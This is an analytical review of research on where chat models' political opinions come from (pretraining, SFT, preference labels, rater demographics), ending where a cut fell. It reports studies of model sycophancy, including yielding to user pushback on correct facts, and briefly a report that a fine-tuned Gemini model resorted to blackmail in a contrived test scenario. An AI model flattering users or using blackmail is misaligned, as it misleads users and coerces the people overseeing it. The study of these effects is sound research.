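Groups of raters may differ in their taste in style as well as their values, so a difference in which replies they pick may not reflect their values. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the warm reply leans left in 80% of pairs. If Democrats pick the warm reply 80% of the time, Republicans pick it 60% of the time, and neither group pays attention to stance, the left-leaning reply wins 68% of the Democrats' comparisons and 56% of the Republicans'. A model trained on the Democrats' labels would move further left than one trained on the Republicans', and the 12-point gap would look like a difference in values.

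How often this happens depends on how much groups differ in the styles they prefer. *HumT DumT* (2025) provides some evidence that they may not differ much. The study measured how human-like the tone of replies was in PRISM, a preference dataset with raters from many backgrounds. Raters preferred less human-like replies overall, with no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. The study did not compare raters by political views, though, and human-like tone is only one aspect of style.

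A different problem arises when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other people, receive more technical replies and also like such replies more. Conservative and progressive raters might likewise ask about different subjects, so their labels would differ partly because they had seen different replies. Giving all raters the same prompts, or assigning prompts at random, removes this source of difference.

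A rater may prefer a reply that endorses the user's view because it seems more supportive, or because the rater shares that view. Knowing whether the rater also wrote the prompt could help distinguish these reasons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters' own beliefs matter much, models will become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and labels the replies. If raters mainly like supportive replies, using a different person to label them should make less difference.

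#### Matching style

Researchers can control for style by keeping only pairs of replies that are similarly warm, adjusting for warmth statistically, or rewriting one reply to match the other. Any style feature they don't control for can still make raters appear to have a political preference. In the example, if researchers matched the replies only for length, the left-leaning reply would win 62% of the time because the replies would still differ in warmth.

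Rewriting a text to change one feature can also change other features. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by testing whether a reward model scored film reviews differently if they began with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. A simple comparison of average scores then suggested that opening vowels lowered the score. Comparing each review with a rewritten version gave the same false result, because GPT-4o corrected the typos while it changed the opening. Reber and colleagues solved the problem by rewriting each review twice, first to change the opening and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Neither rewrite had the typos, and the estimated effect was close to zero.

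The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these add a fixed amount to the score, whatever the feature under study. The first assumption may not hold for political rewriting. If a language model writes more coldly whenever it argues for a closed border, each right-leaning version will be colder than its left-leaning counterpart, and a second rewrite won't cancel the difference.

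An even split in matched pairs can mean either that raters are indifferent or that they are divided equally between left and right. If they are divided, a small change in who does the rating could change the model's opinions a lot. Breaking the results down by rater distinguishes the two cases.

Stance and style may also interact. Raters may like warmth only in replies they agree with, in which case no single value of $b$ describes them. They could show a strong political preference between two warm replies but none between two cool ones, so a good test includes both kinds of pair.

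#### Flipping stance with style fixed

Matching uses replies a model has already written, while flipping rewrites one reply to argue the other side with the same length, structure and tone. Flipping seems the most direct way to measure $a$, though readers infer things from a stance that the text doesn't state. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) defines information equivalence as the requirement that changing one attribute in a description should leave people's beliefs about background attributes unchanged. Experiments often violate this requirement. For instance, people who read that a country is a democracy also become more likely to think it is in Europe.

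The problem is common in research on political attitudes. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) points out that telling people a candidate's race may affect their choice only because they infer the candidate's party from it. Similarly, a rater who reads a polite argument for closing the border might assume that the author is hostile to immigrants or that the figures are unreliable, and then mark the reply down for coldness or carelessness that isn't in the text. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains the general problem that researchers want to know the effect of a feature within a text but can usually randomize only whole texts.

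Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which check for differences that should not exist. After flipping a response's stance, researchers could ask raters how warm, accurate and thorough each version seemed. If the ratings differ, the raters' choices may reflect these impressions as well as the stance. Asking about impressions and preferences together could influence the choices, so it may be better to ask different raters the placebo questions.

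In Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, stating background facts in the scenario helped only with those facts and closely related ones. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. This suggests that telling raters both versions of a model's reply contain only verified figures might remove doubts about accuracy without changing their impressions of warmth. An instruction to "ignore style" would probably achieve little.

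#### Using an AI judge

An AI judge holds no convictions in the ordinary sense, but it can inherit earlier raters' politics as well as their taste in style. A shift in opinions that persists after a judge replaces human raters could therefore still come from rater values. If the shift disappears, the judge may lack the raters' politics, their taste in style or both. Replacing the raters provides little evidence by itself, but it is more informative when researchers also match the style of the replies that the judge compares.

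#### Stopping after SFT

Both explanations are about preference data, which developers use only after SFT. Testing the model right after SFT can show how much of the shift in opinions is left for either to explain, but not which is right. If the SFT model already has the chat model's opinions, preference labels did not create them.

Two things complicate this reading. Developers often use replies from existing chat models as SFT examples, and those replies may reflect the values or tastes of those models' raters. SFT also teaches base models to respond to survey questions, so it can reveal a lean the base model already had and make it look new.

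### Other possible causes

Some of the shift may come from something other than the raters' values or style preferences. The four main possible sources are the pretraining text, the pool of candidate replies, the rating guidelines and the developer's written policy on values.

The first of these, *pretraining text*, can affect the result even when the labels stay the same. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. The reward models scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Gemma-based models tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based ones scored words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom", relatively higher. The Gemma and Llama language models already differed in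 the same way before any preference training.

To rule out differences in the labels, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama chat models, with identical preference data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two families narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Closing most of it took about 100,000 pairs or more, and even that did not close the gap between either family and models built on Alibaba's Qwen. So the weights $a$ and $b$ in a reward model depend on the base model as well as on what raters wanted. Researchers comparing two groups of raters need to train both reward models from the same base model.

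The training text and the models also lean the same way politically. Ceron and colleagues classified samples of documents from several training datasets and found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the pretraining data. The ratio was 6.3 in OLMo 3's SFT data and 4.5 in its DPO data. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models trained on them, at 0.88 on average. A model can therefore be trained on politically imbalanced text before any rater has compared two of its replies. But a correlation over eight issues doesn't prove that the text caused the opinions, and a count of left-leaning documents in preference data doesn't show whether the labels favored the more left-leaning reply in each pair.

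The *pool of candidate replies* determines what raters can choose and which positions go with which style. In the worked example, the raters' only preference was for warmth, so the political direction came from the pool. Had the warm reply leaned left in 20% of pairs instead of 80%, the same raters would have picked the left-leaning reply 38% of the time, and training would have moved the model to the right.

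The replies in a pool can also be too similar to reveal rater values. If both replies in a pair take the same position, stance cancels out, so the label contains no information about $a$. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) accordingly distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied how uniform such pools are. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies written to reflect different values, then had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, nearly all the models' replies expressed secular values and emphasized individual autonomy, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model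 wrote four replies to a prompt, at least one reflected traditional or religious values only 15% of the time on average.

Labels from a pool like this would look much the same whether or not religious raters took part. So if changing the raters has no effect, they may have had too little choice between replies, rather than weak convictions. Zhang and colleagues widened the choice by asking one model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Models trained on preferences over these sets also learned to follow each kind of value better than models trained on replies sampled in the usual way, even when those replies came from 21 different models.

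*Rating guidelines* can favor a position regardless of raters' own views. If raters must mark down anything that could demean a group of people, those who want a closed border and those who want an open one may both give lower scores to blunt anti-immigration replies. To measure this effect, researchers would keep the raters and replies the same and change only the instructions.

Existing data makes this comparison difficult because raters' instructions often vary with the prompts. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, raters judged replies to requests for assistance on helpfulness and replies to attempts to provoke bad behavior on harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data divided this way, with the standard to apply included in the input. When they switched the standards, for instance by judging replies to provocative prompts on helpfulness, accuracy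 fell below 55%, close to guessing. Training on data that mixed the standards and prompt types improved accuracy.

A developer's *written value policy* sets out how the model should behave, for example by staying neutral between parties or defending human rights. It can shape the guidelines, the example answers used in SFT and the instructions for an AI judge, so it can move a model's opinions at every stage of training even if no rater agrees with it. The sign of this would be a shift that changes when the developer revises the policy but not when different people do the rating. The policy's effect is much harder to isolate if the developer also recruits raters who share the policy's values, or drops those who often disagree with it, because the policy and the raters' convictions then favor the same replies.

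## At which stage of training do the opinions move?

Preference labels can explain only the changes in opinion that come after SFT. Researchers can measure those changes by putting the same questions to *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

### Opinions in the base model

A base model's opinions are hard to measure. When Liu and colleagues asked three base models to answer survey questions by giving an option's number, each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so its answers were not evidence of its views. Ceron and colleagues got a clearer signal by rewording each policy statement many times. They found that the base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as its later checkpoints, but more weakly, for example toward a larger welfare state and against tighter migration policy. On two of the eight policy issues, they could not tell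 whether it had a stance.

The left lean of OLMo 3's training data also varies by stage:

| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, main phase | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Pretraining, second phase | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The ratio jumps at SFT mostly because right-leaning documents become rare. Their share is 83% lower in the SFT data than in the main pretraining data, while the share of left-leaning documents is 41% lower. The true ratios may be higher because, in a test on news articles, the classifier missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones.

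Stances in the data and stances in the models had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset. Within OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.92 for the base model and its main pretraining data, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO. Ceron and colleagues infer that the models' stances already match the data after pretraining.

That is plausible, but the correlations can't show how much each stage added. A correlation doesn't depend on the size of the stances, so it would stay the same if SFT doubled every one of them. Stances in the four pretraining datasets, some of which were used to train other models, also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3 would probably correlate strongly even with data it wasn't trained on. The direction of the base model's answers is better evidence for an early origin.

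### Supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues followed the change more closely by testing models every few hundred steps during training. Their questions come from PRISM, whose raters in 75 countries wrote 8,100 prompts about values and disputed subjects. They kept questions that have more than one defensible answer and sampled 50 on each of 11 topics, for 550 in total. For each stage of training, they calculated the *drift magnitude*:

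$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

$v(T)_s$ is the average probability that the model's answers on topic $T$ take stance $s$, which can be support, neutral or oppose. A drift of 0.10 in support means the probability of a supportive answer rose by ten percentage points. The *drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before $v(T)_s$ comes close to its highest or lowest value.

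Researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains about 52,000 instructions and answers that text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

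The models had picked up the stances in their training examples. Among the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and only 38% discussed more than one side. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so this stage can change a model's opinions without anyone intending it and without any comparison between answers.

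In the survey experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues controlled the mix of opinions directly. They used Pew questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and had a language model reword each question 25 times. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from the first group, $p$, ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The *agreement score*, $\mathrm{Agr}(p)$, is the share of the model's answers that match the first group, leaving out answers that match neither. The *amplification score* measures how much more lopsided the model is than its data:

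$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats 85% of the time, the amplification score is 15 points. The table averages these scores over three models and three pairs of groups, which differed by party, education or religion. Stages before the last one used evenly split data.

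| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

SFT alone amplified the majority opinion almost as much as SFT followed by DPO, so a strong opinion doesn't require preference data. On questions missing from the training data, the models still moved toward the majority group, but by less than the imbalance in the data, which is why the scores in the last column are negative.

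Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable option. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question would reproduce its data perfectly but have an agreement score of 100%. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. The models still amplified the imbalance on covered questions, but less on every path, and the score fell most for SFT alone.

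The effect was also smaller in a second version of the experiment, in which the models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. They still adopted the majority opinion, but mostly without exaggerating it, and their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. Tests that require an immediate answer may therefore make a chat model look more one-sided than it is when it reasons first.

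### Preference optimization on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log probability per token and doesn't compare the model with its starting version. They conclude that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift".

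Their explanation is that the two answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in style, such as length and tone. Labels on such pairs reveal little about anyone's politics.

But some of the changes the paper reports for UltraFeedback are hard to call minimal. Each cell in the table gives the drift in support, neutral and oppose, in that order, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
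|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 / −5 / +1 | +11 / −10 / 0 | +20 / −18 / −1 |
| DPO | +7 / −13 / +6 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +1 / −10 / +10 |
| SimPO | +11 / −10 / 0 | +18 / −17 / −1 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

Support for climate action rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 18 points. SFT on Alpaca raised it by 15, a change the paper presents as evidence that SFT shapes a model's values. With 50 questions per topic, chance could explain the smallest changes, but probably not these. "Smaller than the largest effects of SFT" would describe the results better than "minimal".

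Neutral answers became less common in all nine cells. With PPO and SimPO, supportive answers replaced nearly all of them. With DPO, opposing answers replaced most of them on immigration and climate action. The labels were the same each time, so the opinions behind them cannot explain the difference by themselves. The algorithms differed, and DPO also ran with a learning rate 20 times as high as the others.

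UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI judge, so these shifts aren't direct evidence about human raters. On the other dataset, which has human labels, the paper shows that stances on abortion stayed roughly stable under all three algorithms.

Much of the drop in neutrality could come from the model becoming more willing to answer. The paper doesn't name the starting model for these figures, but the text around them discusses the small Llama model trained on WildChat, which includes many refusals. If the preference data favored answers that address the question, refusals would become rarer. A model that had declined to discuss climate policy would then answer, and most of its answers might be supportive. Its measured opinion would move even if the labels didn't favor support over opposition.

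### Does support mean a progressive answer?

The three topics in the table are also limited because Bhatia and colleagues code the progressive side of each as "support" (for abortion, for immigration and for action on climate change). A model that became more inclined to agree with whatever a question proposes could therefore look as if it had moved left. They code support the same way for progressive economic policy, labor rights, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, and family values, where accepting non-traditional relationships counts as support.

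The coding separates agreement from progressive politics on only a few topics. Support for the death penalty is usually a conservative position, and support for racism is not a progressive one. Religion is less clear, and support for democracy is neither progressive nor conservative. On the death penalty, a model should move toward opposition if it is becoming more progressive, but not if it is becoming more agreeable. The paper's table for UltraFeedback omits the death penalty.

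Racism would be a poor test topic because the measurement seems to fail on it. In a separate experiment with artificial data, DPO on answers written to oppose racism raised the measured support for racism by 0.18 in a Llama model and 0.17 in a Qwen model. The models probably did not come to support racism. GPT-4o, which classified the answers, may have counted some arguments for racial equality as supporting the topic.

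### Preference data with a clear difference in stance

That artificial dataset shows what preference optimization can do when the two answers in a pair take opposite sides. Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts related to their topics from the two standard datasets. For each prompt, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a given value and one opposing it. One version of the data always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always marked it as rejected.

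The table shows the average drift toward the preferred stance over all 11 topics for two models that had gone through SFT on WildChat. It leaves out the models trained on Alpaca because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen versions, so at least one set must be a mistake.

| Algorithm | Llama, support preferred | Llama, opposition preferred | Qwen, support preferred | Qwen, opposition preferred |
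|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO clearly can change opinions after SFT, so the small changes with ordinary data do not mean that preference optimization is generally unable to move stances. On abortion, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.84 in one version and its opposition by 0.90 in the other. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already favors but moves the model only partway toward the opposite stance. The averages fit this for Qwen but not for Llama, whose opposition rose slightly more than its support.

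PPO's results are more puzzling. On climate action, data designed to reward support raised the Llama model's support by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for ordinary UltraFeedback data, in which the paired answers mostly agree. SimPO raised it by 0.24 with the artificial data and 0.27 with UltraFeedback. If the same Llama model produced both sets of figures, a preference for one stance over the other is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift with UltraFeedback. A more likely cause is some other feature of the preferred answers, perhaps that they are more direct or detailed. The comparison is imperfect because UltraFeedback has about six times as many pairs as the artificial data and so allows more training.

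Preference data can also leave an existing opinion in place. Liu and colleagues used SFT to produce 11 versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that did 99% of the time. They then trained each version further on new mixtures of opinions. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version to an even split. DPO on balanced data changed the models' opinions little, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. So if raters were evenly divided, DPO would largely preserve the opinions the model had learned during SFT.

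### Agreement with the user's opinion

Sycophancy can shift a model's answers too, and researchers have often attributed this to raters who reward flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage: OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The table shows how often the model chose the user's side.

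| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Random choices would match the user about half the time, so even the base models leaned toward the user. A person's stated beliefs are a good guide to what they write next, so a text predictor should use them.

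Yang and colleagues emphasize that the SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the sycophancy of the versions tuned on preferences. This figure understates the effect of the preference stage on Tülu 3 because it includes the base model's sycophancy. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points between its base version and the end of preference optimization, 12.7 from SFT and 7.2 from DPO. SmolLM3 gained nothing from the preference stage, and OLMo 3 gained only 2.2 points.

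OLMo 3's largest increase (11.7 points) came in the last stage of training, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Raters don't compare answers in this stage, so a late change in behavior isn't necessarily a response to their preferences.

The pattern also depends on the kind of sycophancy. When users pushed back against a correct factual answer, the base models gave in more often than the SFT models. The rate at which OLMo 3 gave in fell from 78.4% to 60.5% after SFT, then rose to 63.8% after preference optimization and 67.9% in the final model.

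### A production model

The models in these studies are all open and have at most 12 billion parameters. The closest evidence from a large commercial model is *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team applied only SFT, with Gemini's own data, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the results with the released models.

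The two versions behaved very similarly. The tests covered refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, dilemmas written to tempt a model into misbehaving, cheating on programming tasks, and 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The team had not expected this result and warns against applying it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

None of the tests measured political or moral opinions, so the result supports the findings on opinions only by analogy. It also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked how the pretrained model would score without SFT, but the published comparison doesn't include that baseline. Another commenter suggested that the later training may have been ineffective. In that case, the finding would describe how Google trained these models more than what preference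 optimization can do.

### Earlier raters and inherited example answers

An opinion that appears during SFT may still come from the raters of an earlier model. The answers in WildChat and Alpaca came from OpenAI models already trained on human feedback. The model that wrote Alpaca's answers, text-davinci-003, gave answers to the Pew questions that were closer to liberals' than to conservatives'.

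Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* shows how much the *teacher*, the model that writes the example answers, can matter. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, with answers from different teachers. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With the original answers, which came from two other companies' models, these habits largely disappeared.

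The team could add or remove a habit by changing which teacher answered a small group of prompts, between 5% and 10% of the total. For the doubts about the date, these were the prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect, because the model also learned the habit from the teacher's other answers. A developer who deleted every political example from an SFT dataset might likewise fail to keep the teacher's politics out of the model.

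Liu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with opinions. They had pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, academic knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for an opinion, but smaller models trained on the answers still diverged in the same directions as their teachers for every training path, question set and pair of groups. Two of the three smaller models came from different families than the teachers, so a shared base model can't be the whole explanation.

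Pretraining can also influence the preference stage through the reward model. Christian and colleagues found that the contrast between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, described earlier, extends to moral vocabulary. When ranking answers to the question of what the greatest thing is, the Llama-based models placed words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

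These differences make opinions harder to trace, because a shift that begins in pretraining may first appear during preference optimization, when the model learns from the reward model's scores. A large amount of preference data may not prevent this. Christian and colleagues also examined a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and still found a large gap between Llama and Gemma. The training method for that pair was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

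## Do raters' demographics and convictions show up in the model?

If rater values cause the opinion shift, a chat model's opinions should resemble those of the people who rated its answers. OpenAI's tuned models seemed to fit this in 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups whose opinions were closest to the models' resembled InstructGPT's raters. OpenAI had reported that those raters were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated.

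The figures come from the 19 raters who answered the voluntary survey in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, so one rater's answer changes a percentage by about five points.

| Trait | InstructGPT raters who answered |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven others 5% each |
| Ethnicity (more than one allowed) | Southeast Asian 53%, White 32%, Latino 16%, Black 11%, East Asian 5% |
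| Age | 18–24: 26%; 25–34: 47%; 35–64: 26%; 65 or over: none |
| Education | Undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37%, high school 11% |
| Gender | Male 50%, female 44%, nonbinary or other 6% |

The groups closest to the tuned models stood out for their politics, income, education and lack of religion, but of these traits, the published survey of raters covers only education. Santurkar and colleagues therefore claim only that their results agree with what is known about the raters' demographics. They say they can't conclude that their method recovers the makeup of the rater pool, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models.

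The match looks weaker in detail. Only about three of the raters were American, and graduates in the Philippines may not share the politics of American graduates. Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country, had as many raters as the Philippines, yet Muslims were not among the religious groups closest to the tuned models. Santurkar and colleagues also link the models' poor match with people over 65 to the lack of raters that age. But the base models matched older people poorly too, even though nobody had rated their answers.

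Rater pools also change. The raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, were more likely to be White and American than InstructGPT's. By January 2024, ChatGPT users in 193 countries could give feedback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The InstructGPT survey is therefore a poor guide to who rated any later model.

Even if InstructGPT's opinions closely resembled its raters', the resemblance might come from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI chose the raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, including political text. It used a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement for each task. The instructions also changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, while the rule described earlier, which put truthfulness and harmlessness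 first, applied to the final evaluations.

### Training models on one group's ratings

A better test is to train the same model on ratings from different groups and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did this with 1,095 raters from the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated every reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

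All the raters drew from the same pool of 1,761 prompts and replies, so differences between groups can't come from asking about different subjects. An uncensored model wrote the replies, and for some it had instructions to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from each group in a pair. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results.

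| Groups compared | Difference in their ratings | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of giving a higher score for emotional awareness | Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black | Black raters had 44% higher odds of giving a higher score for emotional awareness | Models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher on emotional awareness |
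| Female and male | Men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher score for toxicity | Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity |

So changing the raters can change the model. But Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not political opinions. A model can become more responsive to users' feelings without giving different answers about abortion or taxes.

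Conservatives gave the replies higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. A difference in strictness could explain this even if both groups ranked the replies in the same order. Suppose three replies deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4 for emotional awareness, and training treats every reply that a rater approves as a good example. If a strict rater approves only the 4 and a lenient rater approves the 3 and the 4, the strict rater's good examples average 4 and the lenient rater's average 3.5.

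Whether raters' general leniency or strictness affected the model depends on how the researchers turned ratings into training pairs. If a rater compares two replies directly, general leniency has no effect because it applies equally to both. Strictness can come from values, as when women object to a sexist reply that men let pass, or from a habit of giving low scores.

GPT-4o-mini's scores matched those of human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 responses, but they may be closer to how liberal or White raters judge emotional awareness. If so, part of the gap would reflect how closely each group's judgments match GPT-4o-mini's.

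Raters within each group also disagreed considerably. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters, and 0.38 among both women and men. A developer who recruits more conservatives will therefore still get a wide range of judgments, with a somewhat different average.

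Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their ratings of toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness, even though some of the replies came from a model told to answer as a Republican or a believer in patriarchy. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity from those trained on conservatives' ratings. Similarly, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's. If a group's whole outlook passed into the model, training on its ratings of one trait would probably affect other traits too, though these comparisons could have missed a small effect.

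How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. When they kept every rating, training reduced toxicity by 24.2 points. When they replaced each reply's ratings with the majority rating, the reduction was 15.8 points. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. When they used only replies on which all raters agreed, the reduction was 3.9 points.

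A small informal experiment found no sign that a model picks up the opinions of its raters' country. Four copies of a Qwen model were trained on neutral conversations from PRISM, one copy each for raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. No copy matched its own country's survey answers reliably better than it matched the other countries' answers. All four were closest to American and British opinion, which suggests that the base model's opinions outweighed the new data. This is weak evidence because the model had only 0.5 billion parameters and each country supplied only about 600 pairs. The pairs also left out political conversations, so the raters had little chance to express political convictions.

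A direct test would have liberals and conservatives compare the same political replies, train one model on each group's choices, and ask both models about politics. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* comes close, but it builds its preference pairs from survey answers instead of having people compare replies. Survey answers contain only the position, whereas a person reading two full replies also reacts to their length, tone and accuracy, so convictions could affect those choices less than they affect survey answers.

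### Groups differ on politeness and fairness

A gap between groups of raters can look like a difference in values when it comes from their taste in tone. Groups do differ in how polite they find the same text. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 506 people, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race, rate the politeness of work emails from 1 to 5, which produced 25,042 ratings. With the email held constant, Black raters scored 0.19 points higher than Asian raters, and people with a college degree scored 0.15 points lower than people with only a high school education. Raters aged 50 to 54 scored 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25, the strictest age group. Women scored only 0.04 points lower than men.

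These differences are modest compared with the differences between emails. About two-thirds of the emails were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. The originals averaged 2.8 and the rewritten ones 3.6. Most groups would probably pick the rewritten version as more polite, however strictly they usually rate.

Some groups may give higher politeness ratings because they use the upper part of a rating scale more. In a separate task, Pei and Jurgens had 262 people rate how offensive they found Reddit comments. Black raters scored the comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Both higher-scoring groups also gave higher politeness ratings. Scale use can't explain every difference, because Hispanic raters scored the comments 0.41 points lower for offensiveness than Asian raters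 did but showed no significant difference on politeness.

Raters in the study judged how polite an email was, not whether they liked politeness. Two people can agree that a reply is very polite while one finds it considerate and the other evasive. Whether raters like politeness matters more for the surface-bias explanation. The closest evidence on this is the earlier finding from PRISM that demographic groups did not clearly differ in how much they liked a human-like tone.

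Judgments of fairness are closer to values. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 raters two versions of an often toxic comment, such as an insult aimed at one religion and the same insult aimed at another. They asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other. Each rater judged 20 pairs and also guessed what the average American would say.

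Age, politics and education all affected people's own answers. People with only a high school education had 21% lower odds than those with a bachelor's degree of accepting different treatment for the two comments. Politically independent raters had 19% lower odds than Democrats, and Republicans had 10% higher odds, though the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant. The odds therefore didn't rise or fall steadily from left to right.

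The researchers also trained classifiers on each group's labels to see whether the differences carried over. The table shows how accurately the classifiers predicted each political group's labels. Guessing would score 50%.

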